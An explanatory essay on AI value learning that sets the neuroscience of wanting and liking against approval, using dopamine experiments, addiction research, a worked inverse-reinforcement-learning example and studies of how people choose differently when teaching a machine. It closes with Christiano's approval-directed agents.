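# Learning human values from demonstrations, and the wants and pleasures people do not endorse

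## Wanting, liking and approving, and the question of which examples to learn from

Value learning is artificial intelligence research that tries to infer from data what people value, so that a machine can act on it. Most of the data are demonstrations, which are recorded examples of a person acting or answering, such as a log of a taxi driver's routes or a click on the better of two chatbot replies. The alternative, writing out what people value as explicit instructions, tends to fail in cases nobody thought of.

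A value learner usually stores its conclusions as a reward function, a rule that scores each outcome by how good it is for the purpose of choosing. This idea comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. In *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, Tomasik (2014) describes the simplest set-up. An agent in some state picks an action, moves to a new state and may receive a reward. Over time it changes its choices to increase the total reward it can expect over its lifetime, with later rewards counting for less. The programmer supplies the rewards in this set-up. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system instead receives the behaviour and a model of how people choose, and looks for a reward function under which that behaviour would make sense.

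Developers now routinely train models on human preferences, for instance by having people rank and compare answers. IEAI (2026), an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, describes these methods and cautions that what people do may not match what they desire. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, annotated 94 papers on value alignment and found that most never define human values and use "preferences" as a stand-in. But a person can prefer something in one sense and not in another at the same time.

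### One person and a packet of biscuits

A woman who has decided to cut down on sugar comes home to an open packet of biscuits and eats one. Wanting is the motivation that led her to take it, and a person can want something whether or not they enjoy it. Liking is the pleasure she gets from the taste. As she eats, she wishes she had not bought the biscuits, so she does not approve of what she is doing. Approving, or endorsing, means judging that something fits one's goals and the person one means to be. By the fifth biscuit, most of the pleasure has gone, but she still wants more.

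She wants the biscuits and enjoys them, but she doesn't approve of either the wanting or the enjoyment. A camera in the kitchen would record her eating five biscuits, while a questionnaire the next morning would record that she would rather not eat biscuits, and both records would be accurate.

Stories like this are weak evidence that wanting and liking are different. A sceptic could reply that they are the same thing, and that the fifth biscuit was just a bit less nice than the first. Until the late 1980s, most neuroscientists would have agreed.

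### How experiments on dopamine pulled wanting and liking apart

Dopamine is a chemical messenger between nerve cells, and for years the standard view was that it produces pleasure. The neuroscientist Roy Wise had good evidence for this. Animals on drugs that block dopamine gradually stop working for food, just as they do when the food stops coming, as if the food no longer gave them pleasure. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge (2018) admits that he believed it too.

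The weak point is that giving up work shows only a change in pursuit. To measure pleasure separately, Kent Berridge's laboratory at the University of Michigan used facial expressions. Human infants lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one, and apes, monkeys and rats do much the same. As *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* explains, the experimenter puts the taste straight into the animal's mouth, so the animal does not have to approach, choose or even voluntarily swallow anything. Counting how much an animal eats would mix its motivation into the result.

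Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, used a nerve poison to destroy up to 99% of the dopamine in the relevant parts of rats' brains. Such rats can still walk, chew and swallow, but they starve next to food unless someone feeds them artificially. Their facial reactions to sugar, such as lip-licking, and to bitter quinine were the same as those of healthy rats. They also learned to dislike a sweet taste after training gave it bad associations, and a sedative that makes food more palatable to ordinary rats did the same for them. These last two results show that the lip-licking was not just a leftover reflex, because a fixed reflex would not have changed with the value of the taste.

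Raising dopamine has the opposite effect. *Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards* (2003) reports on mice with a mutation that leaves them with 10% of the normal amount of the protein that clears dopamine away, and so with 70% more dopamine between their nerve cells. In a runway with a sweet reward at the end, these mice left the start box sooner, paused less, resisted distractions better and went more directly to the goal. They also needed fewer trials to learn the task, so the runway results alone do not cleanly separate wanting from learning. When given sugar, the mutant mice showed no more pleasure in their faces than ordinary mice did.

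On Berridge's account, pleasure depends on a few small brain sites called "hedonic hotspots", each about a cubic millimetre in a rat. Injecting opioids or certain other substances into these hotspots can double or triple the facial signs of liking, but dopamine never has this effect. The same injections just outside a hotspot can still cause intense wanting, sometimes while reducing liking. Berridge suggests that this may be one reason intense pleasures are rarer in life than intense desires.

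Inverse reinforcement learning, if run on these animals, would infer from the behaviour of the rats without dopamine that sugar is worth nothing to them, and from the behaviour of the mutant mice that sugar is worth more to them than to other mice. If the faces are a fair measure of pleasure, neither inference would match the pleasure the animals get from sugar.

The rats' facial expressions may not be a fair measure of liking, because rats cannot report what they feel. Some researchers hold that an emotion is only a conscious feeling and that only a verbal report can establish it. People can give such reports. When researchers blocked volunteers' dopamine receptors or lowered their dopamine through diet, the volunteers' ratings of how much they wanted more food, cocaine or heroin fell, but their ratings of how much they liked it did not. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization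 Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, add that people with Parkinson's disease, who lack dopamine, give normal ratings to chocolate and vanilla milkshakes even when they are apathetic about getting them. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, a review of disorders in which people seem to lose pleasure, interprets the animal and human evidence in the same way.

Neuroscientists disagree about what dopamine does. *Putting desire on a budget* cites experiments by John Salamone and colleagues in which changes in dopamine did not affect animals' food preferences when the food was free, and altered their choices only when they had to work for the preferred food. Dopamine may therefore affect how willing an animal is to work for food, and "wanting" may be too broad a word for that. The disagreement makes little difference to a value learner, because on either reading how hard an animal pursues something can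 change while its pleasure stays the same.

Edmund Rolls's theory of motivation is more awkward for the distinction between wanting and liking. According to *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, genes specify certain rewards as goals, and the same specification accounts both for working to get the reward and for the emotion on receiving it. That would be efficient for evolution, and it gives a reason to expect wanting and liking to occur together in ordinary life. Most of the clear separations between them come from poisons, mutations, electrodes and drugs. These are good evidence that two processes exist, but rather poor evidence of how much they diverge in an everyday setting such as a kitchen.

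### Addiction as wanting that outgrows liking

Addiction is the main case outside the laboratory in which people's wanting and liking seem to separate. Terry Robinson and Berridge proposed in 1993 that repeated, intermittent use of a drug makes the dopamine system of some vulnerable people over-reactive to the drug and to anything that reminds them of it, and that this change lasts for months or years after they stop. Because that system drives wanting and not liking, they come to want the drug more without liking it more.

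The theory does not require pleasure to fade, and often it doesn't. Robinson and Berridge cite a study that followed drinkers for ten years. Among those who developed an alcohol disorder, wanting rose while liking "remained high and stable". Some Parkinson's patients have developed sudden compulsions to gamble, shop, binge or pursue sex after taking certain drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors. Berridge puts the share of patients affected at 15% or more, while Robinson and Berridge give a figure of up to 45% for strong new urges of any kind. Some patients also take far more of their medication than prescribed, and they do not necessarily like it more than other patients do.

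In one experiment, cocaine users could press either of two buttons. On one day, one button delivered salt water and the other a dose of cocaine too small for them to feel. They told the experimenter that both buttons were worthless and that they had tried them about equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. Their behaviour shows a motive that brought them no pleasure and that they could not report.

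Other researchers explain addiction by the urge to escape withdrawal, by habit, or by weak control from the frontal parts of the brain, and some deny that addicts act under compulsion at all. Robinson and Berridge answer that people relapse long after withdrawal has passed, and that finding money and a dealer every day takes too much ingenuity to be a habit. They accept weak control as a contributing cause. However, they are reviewing their own theory, and it concerns a minority of users. By their figures, 25 to 40% of those who try heroin become addicted. Value learning can rely on a more modest claim, that in some people strong and persistent pursuit is a bad guide to what they enjoy, and the evidence for that looks solid.

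### Approving has no comparable evidence

Berridge divides reward into wanting, liking and learning, and does not include approving. No toxin, mutation or electrode in this literature removes approval while leaving wanting and liking intact. It is hard to see how an experiment on rats could do this, since a rat has no facial expression that shows whether something fits the kind of animal it wants to be.

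The closest distinction to wanting versus approving is one between two kinds of wanting. Berridge writes 'wanting' in quotation marks for the pull set off by a cue, such as the sight of a biscuit. He separates it from cognitive wanting, which aims at a goal and draws on memory and on expectations of what an act will bring. The two usually occur together, and the pull strengthens the plan. When doctors switched on an electrode in one German patient's brain, he remarked that he was in Cologne, had never seen the cathedral and intended to go. He went the day after his operation. But cognitive wanting isn't approving either, since a burglar can plan a burglary carefully and be ashamed of it.

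Robinson and Berridge also describe control by the frontal cortex as a restraint on urges, but restraint isn't the same as approving either, because people restrain themselves for reasons they don't endorse, such as the fear of getting caught. So wanting and liking have experimental support, while the evidence for approving comes mainly from introspection and what people say about themselves. Approving may still be real, since Robinson and Berridge describe addicts who take drugs despite a sincere desire to quit, and that desire is difficult to describe without something like approval.

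### The grid of eight combinations

An online essay of 2011, about why people fail at goals they have set themselves, put the three side by side. It took wanting and liking from the neuroscience and added approving, for thoughts that are "ego-syntonic", a psychiatrist's term for what fits a person's image of themselves. If each component is either present or absent there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, and the essay has an example for every one. Four of them:

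| Wanting | Liking | Approving | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | Romantic love |
| yes | no | no | Coffee, for someone who no longer enjoys it but feels she has to have it |
| no | yes | yes | Reading non-fiction, which the reader enjoys but can rarely bring himself to start |
| no | no | yes | Working in a soup kitchen |

A 2018 post on preference types introduced the grid to value learning. It kept the eight cells, changed most of the examples, and proposed that a machine learn a separate reward function for each component and then combine the functions by some rule. It also concluded that the components are independent, because every cell has an example.

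That last step does not follow, at least if "independent" has its usual statistical meaning. An example in every cell shows that the components can part. It doesn't show how often they do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone sorted 1,000 moments of a person's week and found 470 with all three components present, 470 with none, and 10 in each of the six mixed cells. Every cell would be occupied, and yet any two components would agree 960 times out of 1,000. In such a life it would hardly matter which component a machine learned from. If the mixed cells held half the week, it would matter enormously. (One of the 2011 examples is also a guess about an experience nobody had: a person who has never wanted heroin and disapproves of it would, the essay supposes, like it if he took it.)

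The cell for things people approve of but neither want nor like has a different problem. The 2018 post puts working there, but this contradicts its definition of wanting as whatever triggers a person to act, which it says must always come before acting. If wanting precedes every act, then anyone who goes to work wants to, at least a little, and the cell should contain only tasks that people leave undone. The rats without dopamine give the strict definition some support, since they did nothing, not even routine activities.

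Perhaps "yes" and "no" in the grid should read "strongly" and "weakly". It seems more natural, though, to use Berridge's distinction and say that the worker feels no pull towards the office but acts on a cognitive want, for the salary or for the sake of a colleague. But if people can act on plans they approve of without feeling any pull, then behaviour comes from both wanting and approving, and anyone who infers wanting from behaviour will mistake some approving for wanting.

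### Typed commands, and a question about the starting examples

The 2011 essay also argues that approving of an act rewards it only mildly. That is enough to motivate acts that take almost no effort, such as telling friends that one is going to learn Swahili, but nowhere near enough for the months of study. The essay then applies this to future machines that are nearly omnipotent and act on people's preferences. People would presumably tell such machines their preferences through low-effort channels like typed commands, so the machines would act entirely on what people approve of.

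The idea is suggestive but limited, because a low-effort channel makes it easier to act on wanting and liking as well as approving. Ordering a takeaway at midnight takes two taps on a phone, and many people who do it do not approve of doing it. The argument works best when nothing tempting is in sight and someone is calmly describing what a machine should do for them. People writing examples for a machine to learn from are, admittedly, in a situation close to this.

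A commenter on the 2018 post pointed out that most methods of value learning have to generalise from an initial set of examples. The commenter asked whether a system would value wanting and liking too little if those examples came only from approving, or whether everything would probably be fine because people wouldn't approve of bad things.

A set of approved examples can include something bad or omit something good. The commenter's hopeful suggestion addresses only the first problem, where it has some force. A Parkinson's patient whose medication has made him gamble would be unlikely to offer his evenings at the casino as a model of how to help him. But approval gives no obvious protection against omitting something good. The woman in the kitchen would rightly remove the fifth biscuit from the record. She might well remove the first one too, and then nothing in the record would show that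 she had enjoyed it.

On the other hand, people approve of a good deal of pleasure in general terms, including their own, and a system might learn this from approved examples even if they leave out the pleasures people don't endorse. How much this omission matters therefore depends on how many of their wants and pleasures people approve of, and on whether their general approval of pleasure extends to the particular pleasures they would exclude.

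## How the choice of examples decides which component is learned

Inverse reinforcement learning usually models human choice with a rule that gives the probability that a person picks one option over another, depending on how much better it is. The learner uses this rule to infer the person's values from their choices.

### The logistic choice rule

The simplest rule would be that people always pick the better option. Real records break it quickly, because someone who takes cake on nineteen days and fruit on the twentieth has done something that no fixed reward function allows. The rule also can't tell a slight preference from a strong one, since both would lead to the same pick every time. The usual remedy is to assume that people choose somewhat randomly, but less so when one option is much better. For a choice between two options, this gives the logistic choice rule:

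P = 1/(1 + e^(−d))

Here P is the probability that the person takes the first option, d is how much better that option is than the second, and e is a constant of about 2.718. P is 50% when the options are equally good (d = 0), 73% when d is 1, 88% when d is 2 and 95% when d is 3. If the first option is worse by 3, P is 5%. To infer values from behaviour, the learner solves the formula for d, which gives the natural logarithm of P/(1 − P).

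Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, use a version that covers any number of actions. The probability of an action is proportional to e^(Q/λ), where Q is the total reward the person can expect after taking it and λ sets how randomly they choose. With two actions this is the logistic rule again, and d is the difference in Q divided by λ. A learner that sees only the choices can estimate d but not the difference in Q and λ separately, so it can't distinguish a person who cares a lot and chooses carelessly from one who cares a little and chooses carefully. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) note more generally, in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour.

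The rule does not define "better". The word could mean more wanted, more enjoyed or more approved of, and d will measure whichever of these drove the choices in the data.

### Cake or fruit

The following case is an illustration with invented numbers. A man eats lunch in a canteen that offers cake or fruit for dessert. He wants cake more than fruit by 3 units and likes it more by 2, but he approves of it less by 3. Suppose that his everyday choices follow his wanting alone. Suppose also that when a developer asks him to show how he means to eat, his choices follow his approving alone. A learner that applies the logistic rule would then get these results:

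| Starting examples | How often he takes cake | Value of cake over fruit that the learner infers |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday lunches | 95% | +3 |
| Lunches at which he shows how he means to eat | 5% | −3 |
| An equal mix of the two | 50% | 0 |

The learner's arithmetic is correct in every row. The first number measures his wanting and the second measures his approving. The 0 in the last row is the oddest result, because it would mean that he doesn't care which dessert he gets, when his wanting, liking and approving each favor one. More examples in the same proportions would only increase the learner's confidence in that 0.

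His liking for cake, the 2, appears nowhere. A mix of about 92% everyday lunches and 8% demonstrations would happen to produce a 2, but the learner couldn't tell from the data that this mix was the right one. To find out how much he enjoys cake, the learner would need data that depend on his enjoyment, such as ratings he gives while eating.

Real everyday choices are unlikely to follow wanting alone, since approving also has some influence on them. If his everyday choices followed a blend of four parts wanting to one part approving, d would be 1.8 and he would take cake about 86% of the time. The learner would store 1.8, which is close to his liking only by coincidence.

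### Two ways for a pleasure to go missing

Now suppose the developer uses only approved examples. The system could then undervalue the man's pleasure in cake for two quite different reasons.

In one, the examples include his dessert choices, and he takes the fruit. The learner infers −3, which is correct as a measure of approval. The number is misleading if someone uses it to measure pleasure, because abstaining then counts as dislike. If his friends asked an assistant with this reward function what to serve on his birthday, it might tell them he doesn't like cake.

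In the other, the examples contain no desserts, because he left those lunches out. The learner's prior, the probabilities it assigns before it has any data, then determines what it concludes about desserts. The learner that Ho and colleagues describe uses Bayes's rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each reward function by the probability of the observed behaviour under that function, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the prior gives equal probability to two reward functions, one in which cake is worth 2 more than fruit and one in which it is worth 3 less. If all the examples concern his emails and his route to work, both functions predict them equally well, and the odds are still even after a million examples.

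A single lunch at which he takes fruit would raise the learner's confidence that cake is worth 3 less from 50% to 89%, because the probability of that choice is 95% if cake is worth 3 less and 12% if it is worth 2 more. A second such lunch would raise it to 98%. More approved examples of the same kind therefore strengthen the mistaken belief that he dislikes cake, but they do not fill the gap left by missing desserts.

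A developer can prevent the mistake about dislike by building the learner to treat the examples only as evidence of approval, but has to add examples or improve the prior to fill the gap.

A learner rarely stores a separate number for each dessert. It scores features that many things share, and much of its prior lies in the choice of features. Approved examples that include ripe peaches may lead it to value cake highly if it describes food by sweetness, but very little if it describes food by added sugar. Neither result is based on evidence about this man and cake. Anyone who hopes that people's general approval of pleasure will extend to the particular pleasures they leave out is therefore relying on the learner's features as well as on the people.

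### What approval already contains

People often approve of something partly because they enjoy it or want it. One way to write this down is

A = aL + cW + other things

where A is how much more a person approves of one option than another, L is how much more they like it and W is how much more they want it. The weights a and c are the importance that the person's own approval gives to liking and to wanting. The "other things" include health, promises and the kind of person they mean to be.

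For the man in the canteen, L is 2, W is 3 and A is −3. If a is 0.5 and c is 0.1, his pleasure adds 1 to his approval of cake and his wanting adds 0.3, so the other things must add up to −4.3. On these numbers, the pleasure of cake raises his approval, but his concern for his health outweighs it.

A learner can recover a and c from approved examples if it has separate measurements of liking and wanting and the examples vary enough to tell their effects apart. Suppose a person wants two pears equally and thinks them equally healthy, but likes the riper one more by 2 units. If his approval of choosing the riper one is 1 unit higher, then a is 0.5. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues do something similar with moral values. They represent an agent's value system as a weighted sum of values and learn the weights from demonstrations and comparisons. They tested this in two simulations, one of firefighting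 and one of choosing routes on a road network like Shanghai's, where correlations among the values made the weights harder to learn. Wanting and liking probably cause the same difficulty, because in ordinary life they tend to rise together. If they always rose and fell by the same amount, the learner could find the sum of a and c but not either weight alone.

The formula may also be too simple. A person might give full weight to the pleasure of a concert and no weight to the pleasure of malicious gossip, or even negative weight if enjoying the gossip makes it seem worse to them. No single value of a would then fit, and a learner that assumed one would find some average and apply it to both concerts and gossip.

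Still, the formula clarifies the disagreement over whether approved examples give too little weight to liking. A perfect learner with unlimited approved examples would learn exactly the man's own a and c, but someone could still object that these are the wrong weights for a machine that acts on his behalf, perhaps because his pleasure matters more than he allows. The natural reply is that it's up to him how much his pleasure matters. More approved examples can't settle this, because they would only give more precise estimates of the same weights. The two failures with the cake are different, because both sides would call them errors.

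### Whether people choose differently when they are teaching

The cake example assumes that a person chooses differently when he is asked to show how he means to eat. In 2016, Ho and colleagues tested a version of this assumption in two experiments on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. They recruited 60 participants for each experiment and dropped one or two from each for missing data.

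In the first experiment, participants moved across a grid to reach one of three possible goals, knowing which one was correct. One group earned a bonus for reaching it. The other group earned a bonus based on how well a partner, who did not know the goal, did after watching their moves. The second group tended to choose routes that revealed the goal early, even though any route ending there would eventually reveal it. For the two goals where the researchers could classify each route as revealing or not, the second group took the revealing route on an average of 1.82 out of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for the first group.

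The second experiment used coloured tiles. White tiles were always safe, and each of three other colours was either safe or carried a two-point penalty, with all eight combinations tested. Participants who were only doing the task went straight to the finish. Those who were showing wandered over several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and looped back and forth where two safe colours met. They revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, against 0.10 times in the other group, and the two groups won about the same number of points. Ho and colleagues then ran a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm on the routes. It recovered the true values of the tiles better from showing than from doing, even though it could not take into account that someone was teaching it.

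This is good evidence that people adapt their behaviour for a learner. However, the experimenters set the rewards, which were the same for both groups, so no participant was acting on a preference they felt ashamed of. Showing made the participants' aim easier to infer but did not change it, whereas the man in the canteen pursues a different aim when he demonstrates.

The tile experiment also suggests a further risk with approved examples. People who are demonstrating for a learner go out of their way to step on safe colours, so a learner that knows it is being taught could reasonably infer that a colour they never touch is dangerous. By the same logic, a value learner that saw no cake in a set of approved examples would wrongly infer that the person dislikes cake. A learner that took the examples literally, as ordinary behaviour rather than teaching, would draw no conclusion from the missing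 cake. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, argue that a robot may not know whether a person is teaching or merely acting. They prove that in any game where the human and the robot share the same payoff, taking the behaviour literally is more robust to a wrong guess about whether the person is teaching.

Later experiments come closer to showing a change of aim. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the offer. (This is Chien-Ju Ho, not the Mark Ho of the tile experiments.) In their first experiment, 213 people responded to 24 offers of between $1 and $6 out of $10, and received a small percentage of their winnings from one round as a bonus. The researchers told 110 of them that their answers would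 train an AI that they would meet in a later session. This group rejected more of the offers of $1 to $3 than the other 103 did, but treated the fairer offers no differently. In a second experiment, people also rejected more low offers when training an AI that only others would meet.

These people gave up money to teach a machine to be fair, so a system trained on this behaviour would learn a different reward function than one trained on their ordinary play. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024), by the same team, reports five experiments and finds that the new behaviour lasted. People who had trained an AI in a first session kept rejecting unfair offers later, after the researchers had told them that their answers would no longer train anything. Asking people for demonstrations may therefore change the people as well as the data.

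The participants who trained an AI, like those who did not, may have been acting on what they wanted rather than on what they approved of. According to one prominent theory, people reject low offers because the offers make them angry, and if so, the training may only have given them a better excuse to act on a want. A third paper, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), describes three experiments meant to separate intuition from deliberation. Participants trained an AI that would respond to proposals in a later session, so someone who wanted money had a reason to accept low offers now and teach the AI to accept them too. The participants rejected unfair offers anyway, and Treiman and colleagues conclude that people rely more on intuition when they train AI. That conclusion is not certain, since someone can reject an unfair offer on principle after thinking it through. Even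 so, a developer can't assume that examples are considered judgments merely because people made them for a machine.

### Recommenders built from rushed and unhurried choices

Economists have studied the gap between behaviour and considered judgment by varying how much time people have to decide. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) also starts from the logistic rule. In its model, the probability that a user clicks on a post depends on how much the user values it, and is lower if the post comes from someone of another group, especially when the user decides quickly. If that is right, an algorithm that learns from quick clicks will favour the user's own group more than the user would on reflection.

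To test this, they asked people to choose four of 42 films. Each film came with a recommendation from a stranger, whose randomly assigned name suggested a race and a gender. Some participants had five minutes, a warning that this was not much time, and a clock that counted down in milliseconds. The others had fifteen minutes, an assurance that this was plenty, and a clock that counted in minutes. The first experiment had 981 participants and the second had 753, all of them white men.

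In the first experiment, participants chose about 18% of the films that people from other groups recommended. They were more likely to choose a film if the recommender seemed to belong to their own group, by 1.4 percentage points for unhurried participants and 3.1 points for rushed ones. In the second experiment, the effects were 0.8 points for unhurried participants and 0.5 for rushed ones. Neither was distinguishable from zero, and the model predicts a larger effect for rushed participants.

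The researchers then built one recommender from the rushed choices and another from the unhurried ones, and tested both on the same held-out participants. In the first experiment, the rushed-choice recommender placed own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher than the rest, and the unhurried-choice recommender placed them about 1 place higher. In the second experiment, the differences were 3.3 and 1.9 places. A recommender averages over many people, which removes much of the noise, so it can show a bias that is hard to detect in the choices themselves.

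All four figures for the recommenders differ reliably from zero. The more relevant claim is that the rushed and unhurried recommenders differ from each other, but Agan and colleagues support it in their text only by comparing the figures, without testing the difference. The evidence that rushed and unhurried choices differ is weaker still. Agan (2025) registered a follow-up, also titled *Automating Automaticity*, which planned to recruit 1,600 white men and make the difference between rushed and unhurried choices its main outcome. According to the registration, the study could reliably detect a difference of 2.1 points. The difference in the original first experiment was 1.7 points, so even the larger study might miss an effect of that size. The registry entry, last updated in July 2025, lists no results.

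In the second half of the 2023 paper, the researchers moved from the laboratory to Facebook, where they compared News Feed, which ranks posts from a user's friends, with People You May Know, which suggests new friends. In a survey of 300 users, people reported giving less thought to scrolling through posts than to adding friends. For the audit, 662 American users shared their screens and rated each personal post among the first 60 from 1 ("can skip") to 7 (definitely wanted to see). Among posts that a user rated equally, News Feed placed those by people of the user's own race 1.19 places higher. The researchers also examined the friend suggestions for 436 of these users and found no detectable bias. An audit of 200 Hindu and Muslim users in India had a similar result. News Feed placed posts by people of the user's own religion 1.11 places higher, and the researchers detected no bias in the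 friend suggestions.

Some figures from the American audit resemble the cake example. Of the ten posts that users said they most wanted to see, 44.7% came from their own group, compared with 50.5% of the first ten posts News Feed showed them and 59.9% of the last ten they had reacted to or commented on. The last figure covers the 104 users for whom the researchers recorded reactions and comments. On this measure, News Feed's ranking fell between users' stated preferences and their behavior.

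The comparison between the two Facebook algorithms is less controlled than the film experiments, as Agan and colleagues acknowledge. The algorithms differ in many ways besides the speed of the behaviour they learn from, and outsiders don't know how they work. The users' ratings also differed in kind, because they rated how much they wanted to see each post but how familiar they were with each suggested friend, which is not a preference.

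Whether people rushed or deliberated does not show whether they approved of their choice or merely wanted it. A man who pulls a child back from the road acts in an instant and approves of it entirely, while a man who orders a cake on Monday for delivery on Thursday has had plenty of time to think and may still wish he were not doing it. The experimenters didn't ask anyone whether they endorsed their choice of film, or whether they enjoyed it. Even the Facebook ratings used as "preferences" came from asking users what they wanted to see. The study can support the claim that a learner's conclusions depend on the conditions under which people chose, but not that slower choices reveal approval.

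Agan and colleagues call deliberate choices "preferences" for convenience and accept that nobody can know a person's true preferences for certain. The Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago, repeats that caveat in its summary of the paper. But it also gives the example of someone who picks a doughnut when thinking fast and a banana when thinking slowly, and suggests that we can infer from this that they truly prefer the banana. That may be right if "prefer" means "approve of", but the slower choice is no evidence that the banana gives them more pleasure.

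This matters for the paper's proposed remedy, in which a platform would survey a small number of users about what they value, predict for each type of content how far behaviour departs from the answers, and correct its rankings by that amount. This seems sensible for racial bias that users don't want. But the man in the canteen puts cake at +3 in his behaviour and −3 in his stated judgment, so the correction would remove 6 units as bias without counting his enjoyment. *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025), a later paper involving two members of the team, goes further in this direction and argues that algorithms could help people reason towards judgments that they would stand by on reflection.

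### Asking for the facts and asking for a verdict

Examples can be labels as well as actions. Labels are people's answers to questions about an image or a text, and the wording of the question matters. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) made up four simple codes: a dress code, a rule for school meals, a rule about dogs in an apartment building and a policy for comments in an online forum. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For every code they collected 2,000 images or texts, and 20 people labelled each item under each of two conditions.

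In the descriptive condition, participants said whether each feature was present, without seeing the rule. The researchers then counted an item as a violation if it had any of the three features. In the normative condition, participants saw the rule and said directly whether the item broke it. People found fewer violations when they judged them directly, although the two procedures should logically agree. The average gap was below 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. Verdicts differed significantly between the conditions on 37.8% of the meal images.

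The researchers ruled out some simple explanations for the gap. It remained when they told the descriptive group about the setting, for instance that the clothes were for an office or a school. In a check on part of the data, it also did not matter whether people gave the verdict before or after listing the features. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt in close cases because a wrong verdict could harm somebody, and so may seem worse than a wrong description.

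Models trained on the descriptive labels were less accurate at predicting people's direct verdicts than models trained on those verdicts, and they predicted violations too often. On average, accuracy fell as much as if the researchers had corrupted 20 to 40% of the labels or thrown away at least half of the data. The models were ResNet-50 for images and ALBERT for text, both small by the standards of 2026. A larger model would not obviously help, because the descriptive labels themselves differed from people's verdicts, and a better learner would reproduce those labels more faithfully.

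The experiment concerns approval only indirectly, because the participants judged other people's clothes, dogs and meals by rules the researchers had invented. They did not say what they wanted or liked, or judge their own lives by their own goals. All came from Mechanical Turk, and Balagopalan and colleagues say that other groups might answer differently.

Still, the result bears on how a developer should collect approved examples. One method is to ask people for their goals and then work out which of their actions fit. By this method, the woman who is cutting down on sugar disapproves of all five biscuits, because they contain sugar. The other method is to show her the record and ask which biscuits she minds having eaten. She might let the first one pass if people are as lenient with themselves as these participants were with strangers. That is an open question, and some people are much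 harder on themselves than on anyone else.

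## The view that approved examples are enough

People demonstrating their values to a machine would probably include many pleasures. Most people approve of holidays, jokes and birthday cake, and would think a life without them worse. A commenter on the 2011 essay did not intend to treat their wanting and liking as moral agents, but said that the part of them that approves of things also approves of the liking part being happy.

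This gives approving an advantage over wanting and liking. In the formula for approval, the pleasure that the man in the canteen takes in cake already counts towards his judgement of it, but a developer could learn nothing about his judgement from ratings of that pleasure. If a developer can learn from only one of the three, approving looks like the best choice, because only approving can take the other two into account.

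Approved examples can also include statements. The man would probably endorse "I want to enjoy my food", and a developer could add that to the set. A learner with that statement would at least have a reason to find out what he enjoys, even if he chooses fruit in every demonstration.

### Urges that people disown

The other half of the case is that approved examples leave out compulsions. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt explained what sets compulsions apart in a 1971 paper on free will, which Pomona College summarises in notes for a philosophy course. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke. A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire. Frankfurt cared most about second-order volitions, which are desires for a particular first-order desire to be the one that moves a person to act. He imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their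 craving so that he can understand them, but does not want to act on it. The doctor has a second-order desire but no second-order volition.

Frankfurt then compares three addicts. The unwilling addict craves the drug but wants the craving not to move him to act. When he gives in, he can say that a force other than his own made him do it. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction. According to Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory*, if a desire to abstain ever became stronger than his craving, he would do whatever it took to get his craving back. The wanton addict has no preference about which of his desires he acts on.

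All of these people take the drug, so a value learner that watched them could infer the same reward function for each. Approved examples would distinguish them, because the unwilling addict would leave the drug out, the willing addict would include it, and the wanton addict would have no approved examples to give. This seems clearly right for the unwilling addict, since a machine that kept supplying him because he kept using would work against him by serving a desire he does not endorse.

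The wanton addict is a harder case because a wanton can't supply approved examples. Frankfurt also counts young children and all non-human animals as wantons, and they plainly enjoy things. Defenders can reply that adults approve of babies being comfortable and dogs being happy, so adults' examples would cover them. That works as long as the adults care, but it makes a baby's comfort count only because somebody else approves of it.

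The Pomona notes also raise the question of why Frankfurt stops at the second order. The woman with the biscuits wishes that she did not want them, and she might also wish that she were less strict with herself about food. That would be a third-order desire, and there could be a fourth. A defender can avoid this regress by treating approval as a judgement rather than another desire. She considers the biscuits, her diet and her strictness together and reaches a verdict. This reply seems sound, but it leaves open how long she should think before her verdict counts.

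Lewis (1989), in *Dispositional theories of value*, used a similar idea to define value. He held, roughly, that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. Philosophers usually summarise his account of valuing as desiring to desire, so the pleasure of a biscuit would be a value for the woman if she would want to want it under ideal conditions. Lewis lists the questions that his definition raises, including which conditions are ideal and who "we" are, and a developer who relies on approved examples faces both of these.

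Deciding whose approval to use is difficult because people may disagree. *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value* (Egan 2012) discusses this problem, which recurs for theories of this kind. For an assistant that serves one person, that person's approval is the obvious choice, but there is no obvious choice for a chatbot that gives everyone the same answers.

### Choosing the action that a person would rate highest

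In the 2010s the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed building "approval-directed agents". At each step, such an agent estimates how its human overseer would rate each available action, on a scale from 0 to 1, if she understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. It then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

The overseer doesn't have to rate every action, because the agent predicts her ratings. In the version that learns from examples, she can rate any action at any time, even one the agent did not take, and the agent uses her rating to improve its predictions. Christiano was less comfortable with this version than with one that could work from a plain-language description of her approval, and he would not have used it where the stakes were high.

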